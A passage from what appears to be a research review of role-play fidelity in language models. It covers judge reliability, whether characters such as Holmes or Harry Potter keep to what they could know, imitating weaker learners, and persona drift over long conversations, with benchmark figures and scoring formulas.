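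A drop in score when the character's name is removed would mean that the name supplied something useful that the rest of the prompt did not. If the score doesn't drop, the model may be building the character from the description alone, it may have recognised the character anyway, or the grader may be too coarse to detect what was lost. Asking the model to guess who it is playing would help to separate these explanations, as would giving it a profile that contradicts the famous version, such as a Holmes who is bored by crime and devoted to his garden. If the model still plays the familiar Holmes, it is relying on memory.

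A model's recall of the Sherlock Holmes stories isn't evidence against an underlying simulator, because a network that learned to continue those stories should write a better Holmes when the prompt names him. But a high score for a famous character doesn't show that the model can play an unfamiliar character from a page of description, so scores for famous and invented characters shouldn't be averaged together as if they measured the same skill.

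### Whether adjectives define a character

Many profiles rely heavily on lists of traits. Yi and colleagues' profiles, for example, combine a short description with adjectives from a fixed list of 77. Kate, from *East of Eden*, is malicious, cruel, selfish, manipulative and cold. Lilith, from *City of Glass*, has the same adjectives except that "wise" replaces "cold", yet the average penalty was 3.70 for Kate and 1.89 for Lilith. Those averages may rest on only a few scenes, but something other than the adjectives clearly determined how well the models did.

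Peng and Chen's second experiment is also a problem for trait profiles. They added a Myers-Briggs type, a four-letter personality label such as INTJ, to the anonymous prompts. In one version the model chose the label by answering a personality questionnaire in character, so the label added no new information about the character. GPT-4o's score for behaviour still rose from 2.54 to 3.34, a gain more than three times as large as the drop when the character's name was removed. Its score for varied expression rose from 2.02 to 2.94, while its score for accurate knowledge fell slightly. (Gemini's and Llama's scores changed much less.) Peng and Chen describe the new replies as more vivid, with more actions. So a model can get a higher fidelity score by performing in a livelier way, without knowing more about the character.

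Li and colleagues tested whether judges can tell which reply fits a trait. They used replies written to express a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness or extraversion. In the easy test, the judge had to notice when the profile had the opposite trait, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 97% of the time. In the hard test, the mismatched cases used a different trait, and GPT-5.4 scored the intended match above both mismatches 45% to 47% of the time, depending on its instructions. Human raters reached 75% on a separate sample of 50 groups.

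One hard case shows why even people struggled. A friend congratulates a writer on finishing a book. The profile describes the writer as warm, cooperative and empathetic, and in the intended reply she thanks her friend for being selfless and kind. In a mismatched reply, written for an extravert, she thanks the friend and promises dinner and drinks. But a warm and cooperative person might well take a friend to dinner, so the second reply counts as wrong only because the researchers generated it from a different adjective.

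Li and colleagues' remedy, called PRISM, replaces the single overall mark with three narrower questions: what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For each, the judge model chooses between "fits the persona", "unclear" and "doesn't fit", and PRISM records the probability q that the model gives to the first option. The score is the mean of the three:

S = (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) / 3

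If Holmes's reply gets 0.9 for its purpose, 0.8 for its treatment of the client and 0.1 for its wording, the score is 0.6, and the researcher can see that the wording lowered it. With PRISM, the open model Qwen2.5 ranked the intended match first in 68% of the hard groups, up from 37% when it gave an overall mark.

Part of that improvement comes from how the test counts ties. A judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 5 will often give two replies the same mark, which this measure treats as a failure, while probabilities almost never tie. On a measure that gives half credit for ties, Qwen2.5 improved from 72% to 81%, and GPT-5.4 with overall marks scored 79%. Narrow questions still help, but less than in the headline figures. Even with narrow questions, the adjectives still determine what counts as correct.

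### Whether benchmarks agree with each other

Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in a similar order. Across 21 models, Gusev found that PingPong's ranking correlated at 0.84 with that of RPBench-Auto, which uses a very similar method, and at 0.53 with that of a creative-writing benchmark. The higher correlation suggests that the rankings are not mostly noise, but both benchmarks rely on LLM judges and may agree because they share the same biases.

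Zhou and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between benchmark rankings and human ratings. Ten annotators each chatted in Chinese with ten models playing two characters, for at least 20 turns, and gave each model an overall mark. CharacterBench's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.73, SocialBench's at 0.38 and CharacterEval's at 0.21. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance, so the two older benchmarks showed no clear relation to the human ratings. CharacterBench's own correlation was 0.83 for fictional characters but only 0.53 for the rest. An overall mark after a long chat measures how much the annotator liked the performance, which depends only partly on fidelity.

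### Checks before drawing a conclusion

A fidelity result should pass these checks before anyone uses it as evidence about what produces the character:

- **Human agreement.** People have marked a sample of the same kind of replies, and the judge agrees with them at least as well as they agree with each other. *ANIMASK* (2026) applies this rule separately to each of the eight kinds of judgement that enter its results. For villains, the sample needs to include villains.
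- **A different judge.** The result survives a judge from another company, a different marking scale and a correction for length.
- **The wrong profile.** The score falls clearly when the judge marks Holmes's replies against Watson's profile. If it doesn't, the judge is rewarding good writing.
- **Unfamiliar characters.** The result holds for invented characters, or for disguised ones that the model cannot identify when asked.
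- **Something firmer than adjectives.** At least part of the score depends on a fact, a decision or a scene that settles what the character would know or do.

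## Do chat models keep to what the character could know?

What Sherlock Holmes could have known is largely a matter of fact, although whether a reply sounds like him is partly a matter of taste. A detective in 1880s London could not have heard of DNA evidence, so a model playing Holmes must answer without using what it has learned about it. The knowledge boundary is the limit of what the character, as opposed to the model, could know. Output that reveals knowledge from beyond this boundary, or otherwise contradicts the character, is called character hallucination. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, such output may be true and count as an error only because the model is speaking as Holmes.

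A character may not know a fact for several reasons. Some facts lie in the character's future, as DNA evidence does for Holmes. Others belong to another world, like the rules of Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. A fact can also belong to the character's own time and place but have been witnessed only by other people. For example, Inspector Lestrade cannot confirm a deduction Holmes made at Baker Street if Lestrade was somewhere else. Skill raises a similar problem, because a model playing a weak chess player has to miss moves it could find.

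### Asking Harry Potter about next year

Point-in-time testing fixes a character at one moment in a story. In 2023, Chen and colleagues built a set of Harry Potter dialogues to check whether a model's replies suited the character at a given point in the plot. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using questions meant to induce mistakes. The benchmark has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including Harry Potter and The Lord of the Rings. Some questions concern events that happen after the chosen moment or that the character missed. Others concern things the character witnessed or should know, so a model can't succeed by always claiming ignorance.

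One question asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts after failing to get through the barrier at King's Cross station. That happens at the start of his second year, in the next book. Three invented replies show what can happen:

- A correct answer: "What car? Ron and I came on the train."
- A leak: "Sick, mostly. I thought they'd expel us when we hit that tree."
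- An over-refusal: "I don't know anything about King's Cross or how people get to Hogwarts."

The over-refusal is wrong because Harry caught the train at King's Cross a few months earlier. A refusal such as "I can't tell you about the car yet" still leaks knowledge, because a boy who had never heard of the car wouldn't know there was anything to hold back.

The prompt told the models not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o still answered only 46% of those about future events correctly, compared with 74% for events the character had missed and 90% for events the character had attended. So GPT-4o remembered the books well but did worst when it had to leave that knowledge out.

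Ahn and colleagues then split the task into steps. The model first identified the book and chapter the event came from, then received a note if the event lay in the character's future or the character had been absent. GPT-4o's score on future events rose to 94.5%, so it could already date the events without the note. Its score on attended events fell from 90% to 83%, because it sometimes placed an event in the wrong book or chapter and then had the character deny something he had lived through. The note also included an explicit instruction not to answer, so part of the gain may come from following that instruction.

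The judge's personality scores, however, fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. Ahn and colleagues think the judge preferred characters who talked freely, even about things they shouldn't have known. A benchmark that scores only the overall impression of a character could therefore reward a model for using knowledge the character shouldn't have.

### Recognising the boundary and respecting it

A model playing a character may give an answer the character couldn't know, either because it fails to identify the question as outside the character's knowledge or because it identifies this and answers anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests for these separately. The benchmark has 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions and 2,748 questions, which native reviewers checked.

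In one example, the model plays William Shakespeare and is first asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, which it answers yes or no. In a separate conversation, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play. The options include the true answer (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three false ones and "I cannot answer that question", which Shakespeare should choose. Historical characters also get questions about modern things, such as what they do when their smartphone battery dies.

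The table shows how often each model recognised the boundary and how often it declined to answer. The last two columns give the compliance gap, Han and colleagues' term for the share of cases in which the model recognised the boundary in one conversation and answered anyway in the other. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Recognised the boundary | Declined to answer | Gap, modern things | Gap, outside people and characters |
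|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

When the models answered questions beyond a character's knowledge, all six had recognised the boundary more often than they had missed it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash now almost never let historical characters talk about smartphones, yet GPT-5.5 did worst of all the models on questions like the Beth Harmon one.

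To test whether the models were drawing on real knowledge, Han and colleagues also had each model play Beth Harmon and asked her directly who had taught her chess. GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary and then chose the true answer in 519 cases. In 510 of these, it also gave the true answer when playing the other character, so it had the knowledge and failed to withhold it.

GPT-4o's errors look different. In about 570 cases of this kind, it recognised the boundary but answered anyway, and it chose the true option in only 60 of them. Random guessing among the four options other than the refusal would have found the true one about a quarter of the time. When playing Shakespeare, GPT-4o mostly said false things about people he had never heard of. Perhaps it was guessing as Shakespeare might, because the prompt asked for the answer the character would most likely give.

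The format may inflate the gap. "I cannot answer that question" sounds more like an assistant than like Shakespeare, who would more naturally ask who this lady is, so a model trying to stay in character might avoid that option. The test also can't detect over-refusal in these questions, because declining is always correct. And because the outside people and characters are all modern, the results don't cleanly separate the limits of a character's world from the limits of their era. Beth Harmon, for example, is both a stranger to Shakespeare's world and some four centuries too late for him.

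Another experiment put both questions into the same conversation. After GPT-4o had said that Shakespeare did not know Beth Harmon, it declined to answer questions of this kind 80.6% of the time, up from 10.4%. Han and colleagues point out that it may only have been staying consistent with its own "no", but a single question was enough to make GPT-4o respect a limit on the character's knowledge that it otherwise usually ignored.

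### Facts that only someone else witnessed

A character in a novel has no way of knowing some of the facts in it. In *Dracula*, Lucy writes in her private diary that she means to imitate Mina's habit of keeping one. Dr. Seward hasn't read the diary, so he should not be able to say whom she was imitating. In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels to test whether models keep to what a character could know. The character should answer 2,442 of them and refuse the other 1,944.

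Their score is a harmonic mean, which punishes a model for doing well on one kind of question at the expense of the other:

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/A₁ + n₂/A₂)

KBF stands for knowledge boundary fidelity, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions the model should answer and should refuse, and A₁ and A₂ are its accuracies on each. When GPT-5 mini could search the whole novel before replying, it correctly answered 63.8% of the questions it should answer but refused only 10.0% of those it should refuse. An ordinary average over all the questions would be 40%, but the KBF score is 18.9%. With only a character profile, its accuracies were 36.4% and 38.2%, so it was poor at both.

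Tang and colleagues replaced the shared search with a perspective-bounded memory. It stores the scenes each character was present for, told from that character's point of view, along with 12,468 facts. Each fact is labelled with the characters who could know it because they took part in the event, witnessed it, belonged to an organisation where it was public, or lived in a world where it was common knowledge. When the model plays Seward, it can retrieve only Seward's scenes and the facts labelled with his name.

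This raised the KBF score to 73.3%, with 68.1% of answers and 81.2% of refusals correct. When the researchers kept the same facts but ignored the lists, refusal accuracy fell to 49.8%. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because the same kind of list also determines which questions the character should refuse, so the memory contains something close to the answer key. The result shows that good records of who knows what are very useful, but it is weak evidence on whether a model can work this out for itself.

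Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested that ability more directly by putting a fact the character doesn't know in the prompt. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character what they said. The prompt lists the languages the character speaks, and the model, which understands Spanish, has to reply as someone who doesn't.

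Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that is identical except for the hidden object and place. The twins allow Zhang to subtract lucky guesses:

D = (share of replies naming the scene's own fact) − (share naming the twin's fact)

If 70 of 100 characters mention the mirror or the warehouse and 3 mention the twin's object or place, which appears nowhere in their scene, D is 67 percentage points. Across 11 open-weight chat models, D averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for English speech that the record marked as inaudible to the character.

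Most of these models could tell from the record whether the character understood the speech. When asked out of character, 10 of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Counting only the scenes they had read correctly left D almost unchanged, at 68 points. In one reply, a character denied understanding the speech and then mentioned what it was about: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

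Five of the six proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point on the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9 at most. They also relayed what was said in about 99% of replies when the character *had* understood it, so they weren't simply leaving out all speech. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points when the record listed only the character's languages, but at 3 points with a higher reasoning setting.

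A model's success can depend on prompt details that should not matter. Gemma 4 31B scored 0 on unheard speech with one prompt and 62 when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. Changing four features of the prompt together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21. A model tested with a single prompt format can therefore seem to have learned to respect boundaries in general when it has learned to do so only in that format.

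Larger models aren't reliably better at this either. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests an ability called bounding as part of MREval, its set of measures. An LLM judge gives marks from 1 to 10 for avoiding a forbidden answer, such as a plot spoiler, and for handling the question suitably. The English marks for avoiding the answer rose only from 8.46 for the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 8.85 for one about 13 times larger, while those for sounding human rose from 5.28 to 7.50. The smallest model may have avoided the spoilers because it lacked the information to give them. In Zhang's scenes, where every model receives the fact, leakage in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in one with 9 billion parameters.

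Zhang's most reliable remedy was to replace the hidden fact in the prompt with what the character could observe, for example that somebody said something in Spanish. Average leakage across four kinds of hidden fact fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were supposed to know. This remedy can't remove knowledge the model learned in training, such as the events of Harry Potter's second year.

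### Playing someone less able

A strong model asked to play a weak student has to make the mistakes that student would make. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StudentSim* with records of 60 real learners in chess, English as a second language and mathematics. They gave GPT-5.4 each learner's history, asked it to respond as that learner, and compared it with small simulators they had trained first on many learners' records and then on a single learner's.

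In chess, GPT-5.4 picked the player's actual move 23% of the time, against 52% for the trained simulators. Maia2, a specialised program that predicts human moves from a player's rating, did so 45% of the time. In one position where three players made three different moves, the trained simulators predicted all three and GPT-5.4 predicted none. The gap was much smaller in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 picked the student's actual answer 61% of the time and the trained simulators 64%. In English writing, GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 for matching a learner's pattern of errors and the trained simulators scored 0.56.

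These figures show that a description of someone's play is a poor guide to their next move, but they don't show that GPT-5.4 played too well. It could also have missed the players' moves by making mistakes they wouldn't have made. GPT-5.4 did seem to play badly in one position, where it moved the queen to the wrong square after a tutor's questions pointed toward a winning queen check. A chess engine could settle this by rating the model's moves against the player's. If the model's moves were consistently stronger, it would be using its own ability rather than the character's.

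The trained simulators started from a chat model with only 4 billion parameters. So a model of that kind can still imitate a weaker player after post-training, though this took further training on the player's own games.

### Why characters leak

The training that makes a chat model helpful and accurate is a plausible cause of leakage. Post-training rewards the Assistant for answering questions correctly, so when somebody asks Harry about the car, the model may answer correctly even though it was told to play him at eleven. In Zhang's study, leakage was indeed higher when the companion asked what the speakers had said (82 points) than when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it (53 points). But 53 points is still a lot for a question that doesn't ask for the content. Most proprietary models did well despite extensive post-training, so such training doesn't make leakage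 inevitable.

Another possibility is that the model represents the character's viewpoint too weakly for it to control what the character says. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play people who had died and asked them about events after their deaths. The models often answered when they should have declined, and their internal states did not reliably encode whether the person was dead in a given year. But the models in CHARM and in Zhang's study usually described the boundary of the character's knowledge correctly when asked about it, which counts against this explanation.

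Both findings could be true if a model can work out the character's viewpoint when asked but doesn't keep track of it while writing dialogue. Zhang had models list what the character could perceive before replying, and leakage fell by about 65% on average. The prompt worked well for models that left the hidden fact off the list, but badly for those that listed it as something the character had heard.

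Models also struggle to ignore what they know when there is no character to play, so weak character viewpoints can't be the whole explanation. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) both examine instructions to ignore everything after a certain date. The second tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions and concluded that pretending not to know the outcome does not work.

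Zhang suggests that the leaking may start earlier, in pre-training. Novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what their characters failed to notice, so models may be more familiar with continuing a scene using all the information in it than with keeping to what one character knows. Zhang found that models leaked almost as much when they wrote a character's line as the scene's author (76 and 81 points for the two kinds of speech) as when they played the character (82 and 87). That comparison is weaker than it looks, since the same chat models wrote both versions and may have carried the same habits into each. Fiction also contains plenty of characters who don't know what the reader knows, and a researcher would have to count such text to find out whether it is scarce in the training data.

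The best way to separate these explanations would be to give the same scenes to a base model and to the chat model made from it. Since a base model may not follow instructions, both should receive the scene as a story that breaks off where the character is about to speak. The researcher could then measure how strongly each model favours the forbidden fact:

L = log P(scene's own fact | scene) − log P(twin's fact | scene)

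If training for helpfulness causes leakage, L should be near zero in the base model and high in the chat model. If pre-training causes it, L should already be high in the base model, and should fall after more pre-training on stories whose characters stay ignorant. If the model represents the character's viewpoint too weakly, L should be high in both models, but the boundary of the character's knowledge should be hard to detect in the activations at the moment the character speaks, and strengthening it there should reduce the leakage. The test would also need scenes in which the character did hear the speech, because a base model that ignored the whole scene would have an L near zero too.

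The result would also bear on the residual simulator. If a base model limited Harry's answers to what he could know and a chat model didn't, that would suggest that the Assistant's knowledge was getting into the character's answers. If both made this mistake equally often, the cause would more likely be text prediction itself, and the chat model's mistakes wouldn't be evidence that the simulator had gone. TimeChara, CHARM, MREval and the studies by Tang and colleagues and Zhang report results only for post-trained models, so none of them makes this comparison.

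## Do characters keep their personality and voice over a long conversation?

A model playing Sherlock Holmes can stay within the limits of his knowledge and still stop sounding like him. After an hour of conversation, it may not have mentioned DNA, but it may have started thanking the user for thoughtful questions and offering lists of options. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for this gradual movement away from an assigned or default persona. To detect it, they need a way to measure a character's personality and voice at any point in a conversation.

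### Interviewing a character

Psychologists often measure personality with a questionnaire. People rate statements such as "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and psychologists combine the ratings for related statements into a score for a trait such as openness. When a model playing Sherlock Holmes takes the same questionnaire, the instruction to pick a number conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, because Holmes would rather mock the questionnaire than answer it. The model's ratings may also have little to do with how it plays him.

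In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) interviewed the characters instead. They turned each questionnaire statement into an open question and asked it in a fresh conversation, so that one answer could not influence the next. A second model then rated the character's traits from the answers. Its ratings were most accurate when it read several answers about a trait together, as a clinician would, instead of converting each answer into a number. The researchers hid the characters' names from this model so that it could not rely on its memory of them.

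They tested 32 well-known characters, played by GPT-3.5, and used fan votes from a website as the correct personalities. The table shows the results for the Big Five traits, with GPT-4 as the rater.

| | Questionnaire | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Traits rated on the correct side of the midpoint | 63.3% | 76.6% |
| Characters with every trait correct | 7.3% | 31.2% |
| Variation between repeated runs, as a share of the scale | 1.5% | 3.6% |

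Random guessing would get half the traits right, so the questionnaire was not much better than chance. It was also the more repeatable of the two methods. A character can therefore give the same wrong answers every time, so a stable score is weak evidence of fidelity.

The interview still records only what a character says about itself, and those answers can stay stable while different characters start to behave alike. It also compares each character with a single fixed personality. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a poor fit for James Bond, who has changed a lot over two decades of films.

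### Scoring voice and emotion

A character's voice is harder to reduce to traits, but researchers can compare a model's lines with real ones from a script. *EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the sitcom *Friends* because earlier researchers had already labelled its lines with one of seven emotions, including neutral. The model receives the start of an exchange, writes the next line for a character such as Joey, and labels that line's emotion.

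Feng and colleagues scored the wording by converting the model's line and Joey's real line into vectors that represent their meaning, then measuring how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. They scored the emotion by comparing the two labels and giving partial credit for near misses, so surprise in place of joy loses fewer points than sadness would. They also compared how often the real and simulated Joey moved from one emotion to another between lines.

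Telling GPT-3.5 to play the characters made its lines slightly more similar to theirs, raising the similarity score from 0.208 to 0.230, but lowered its emotional consistency with them from 0.44 to 0.40. The same instructions lowered GPT-4o's emotional consistency from 0.48 to 0.42. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 the correct emotion in advance, its similarity score rose to 0.289.

All these emotion scores are low. About 45% of the lines in the data are neutral, so if the test lines have the same mix, a program that labelled every line neutral would score about 0.27 without partial credit. By the same measure, GPT-4o scored 0.34 without a role and about 0.3 with one. The score also depends on the model's own label, which may not match how a person would read the line.

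The played characters favoured neutral, joyful and surprised lines and rarely expressed negative emotions. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training on human feedback or character descriptions that emphasise pleasant traits. More training can change this cheerful bias. Training a small Llama 3 model on real *Friends* dialogue raised its emotional consistency from 0.41 to 0.50, although it also made the six friends too much alike.

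### Drift within a conversation

Most *Friends* exchanges last only a few lines, and measuring drift requires testing the same character repeatedly as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 talk to each other for eight rounds under different instructions. One copy might have to reply in French, while the other had to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the message to the copy under test with a set question, and a program checked whether the reply followed the instruction.

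Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. Li and colleagues suspected that the model was giving less attention to the start of the conversation. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much weight a network gives each earlier token when it produces a new one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the weight on the opening instructions stayed level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Raising this weight made the model follow the instructions for longer. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for all of the drift.

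Those models are now old, and only some of the instructions concerned a character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested personas in seven newer models and still found that fidelity faded over long dialogues, especially when the model had to complete a task while staying in character. The replies also became more like those the same model gave with no persona.

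Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train drift away. They had small chat models play therapy patients, students and ordinary conversation partners for up to 60 turns. Simulated patients are known for sudden recoveries, in which a depressed patient becomes cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. The researchers measured consistency in three ways. Two of the measures are:

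Prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Here P is the description of the character, r₁ to r_T are the character's T lines, and J is an LLM judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The first measure is the share of lines that fit the description. The second scores each line after the first, giving it zero if it contradicts any earlier line. The third uses set questions about the character, such as whether a patient likes crowds, and compares the answers implied by the conversation with the description.

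Suppose a model playing Holmes speaks ten lines and becomes a courteous assistant from the second line on. If it never contradicts itself, it could score 1 on line-to-line consistency, which measures whether its lines agree with each other. But it could score only 0.1 on prompt-to-line consistency, which measures whether they match the character's description, because only the first line does. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap in open conversation, scoring 0.99 on line-to-line consistency and 0.62 on prompt-to-line.

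Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama with reinforcement learning, rewarding each line that fit the description. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, and it stayed high in longer dialogues. An LLM judge supplied both the reward and the main score, so some of the gain may come from Llama learning what the judge scores highly, although human ratings of ten dialogues also improved. The result still suggests that much of the drift in a chat model is avoidable.

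### The pull of the other speaker

A drifting character may be returning to the model's own habits or picking up its conversation partner's. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, separated these possibilities by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either against a copy of themselves (self-play) or against a different model (mixed play). They converted each reply into a vector, so the final self-play reply shows where a model ends up when replying only to a copy of itself.

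Different models ended up in different regions, which Ko and Geiping call attractors. This also happened when they removed the supporting and opposing roles and asked both copies to discuss the topic, so the regions reflect the models' tendencies and not just the roles.

In mixed play, they measured how far model A had moved toward model B:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The vectors s_A and s_B are the two models' self-play endpoints, and m is A's endpoint after debating B. An α of 0 means A did not move toward B's self-play endpoint, and an α of 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku also tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often.

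The α values probably overstate the partner's influence. Random variation in s_A enters both differences in the formula and makes them look more aligned, so α would tend to be above zero even if the partner had no effect. Calculating α for a second self-play run would show how much to subtract. The spread of Claude's habit to other models is clearer evidence of influence.

In debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models also tended to move toward neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose the proposal came to support it. Grok kept a strong position throughout. A debate position is a much less detailed role than Holmes, but these results show that models differ in how firmly they keep to an assigned position.

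### When the Assistant drifts

The Assistant can drift too, which complicates any claim that a character is sliding back toward it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in 57 of people's real sessions with coding agents, some lasting thousands of steps. At various points, they copied the conversation, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original session.

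One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After a real coding session, a model chose Python and praised it, but after meaningless filler text of the same length, it replied that it had no preferences. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

In one long session, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations had a gap of at least 0.30 on five coding-related questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6's was near zero, so newer models aren't consistently more stable.

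Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. It persisted when the software compressed the earlier conversation to save space. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, which suggests that the models were responding to coding work in general rather than to a particular history.

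Claude wrote the agent's side of the session that Ding and colleagues used to compare the 23 models. So for models from other companies, the gap may partly measure how readily they pick up Claude's manner. The models in PALATE's preliminary experiment similarly wrote better after someone else's good replies.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge. Across all sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on the gap's direction, and their pooled average gap was about 1% of the scale. Counts of hedging phrases and expressions of preference did show a shift in the main session, and the judges' scores agreed more closely on which models drifted most.

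It is also debatable whether a model that says it likes Python has left the Assistant persona. The models almost always still identified themselves as AI, and a single persona can change its manner with the situation. Ding and colleagues therefore define drift as a change in manner and make no claim about an underlying self. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which measures drift in a model's activations, found that coding conversations were generally stable.

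### Characters who ought to change

Most of these measures count change as failure, but characters in novels change for good reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training may penalise a justified change of mind. A simulated patient who never improves, whatever the therapist does, would get a perfect score but poorly imitate many real patients.

*ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change how they play a character as the character develops in the story. The benchmark covers 87 characters from 19 novels and describes how each develops along particular lines, called arcs. One of Harry Potter's arcs runs from wanting wrongdoers punished to forgiving them, with several stages between. The benchmark uses the same question at every stage. For example, if a former bully asks for help ten years later, Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in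 the middle and agree near the end. A model that plays him identically throughout will be wrong at some stage, even if its Harry is recognisable.

Language models wrote the arcs, the questions and the expected answers. For the five books in the main test, human annotators checked the arcs and kept 205 of 223. Some questions are set in scenes from the book, some in a new situation in the same world, and others in another era. An LLM judge compares the model's action and reasoning with the expected answer for that stage. It also scores whether the character changes in the right direction across the answers for all the stages.

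The researchers varied how much the model knew about the story. The table shows overall scores out of 100 for three of the six kinds of prompt.

| Model | Character's name and chapter only | Relevant passages from the book | The character's arc so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 56.7 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 47.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 |

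The arc gave the best overall result for every model, including two that Song and colleagues trained. It helped most in situations the novelist never wrote, where there was no passage to look up. Another character's arc from the same book did not produce the same gains, so the format alone doesn't explain them. A very short hint naming the line of development and the current stage worked almost as well as the full arc for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B. These models could apparently play a changed character once they were told which version to play.

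That advantage comes partly from the test's design, because the same process produced both the arcs in the prompt and the expected answers. A reader who interprets Harry differently might disagree with both.

Song and colleagues also shuffled or reversed each model's answers across the stages. This lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for the overall trajectory by only 1.3 to 6.3 points, compared with 8.8 to 23.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model they trained. Since the order made little difference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers probably didn't change much from stage to stage. It seems to have played something closer to a fixed character, even though its individual answers were often plausible.

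ArcANE presents each question separately, so it does not test whether a character would develop properly during one long conversation. To test that, a benchmark would need to specify which events in the conversation should change the character. For example, Holmes might reasonably warm to a client who saves his life, but not to one who has only chatted with him for forty turns.

### What a slide toward the Assistant suggests

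A character who changes without such a reason may be moving toward the Assistant, toward the other speaker, or away from a description that has lost its influence. The simulated patient who suddenly recovers could be doing any of these, since the Assistant tends to be cheerful, the therapist has been encouraging, and the description of the patient's depression is now many turns back. Abdulhai and colleagues' measures detect the recovery but not its cause.

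Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that characters return to the model's default behavior, because they compared each persona with the same model without one. But the two versions would also become more alike if both gradually adopted the user's manner. Li and colleagues showed that a model drifts toward its partner's instruction and loses attention to its own, but both speakers were copies of one model, so drift toward a shared default would be hard to detect. Ko and Geiping could separate a model's habits from its partner's, although their models had debating positions rather than full characters. In ContextEcho, filler of equal length did not produce the same change as real work, so a long context alone cannot explain that drift.

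A better test would have Holmes talk to someone with a strong voice, such as a sailor who swears and speaks in short bursts. Researchers would score how closely each reply resembles Holmes, the sailor, and what the same model says to the sailor without being told to play Holmes. Halfway through, they would repeat Holmes's description in some conversations and insert an unrelated note of the same length in others. If the replies became more like Holmes after the description but not after the note, the original description had probably lost its influence. The unrelated note matters because Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder of the Assistant's role restored the required output format no better than a similar message without the reminder.

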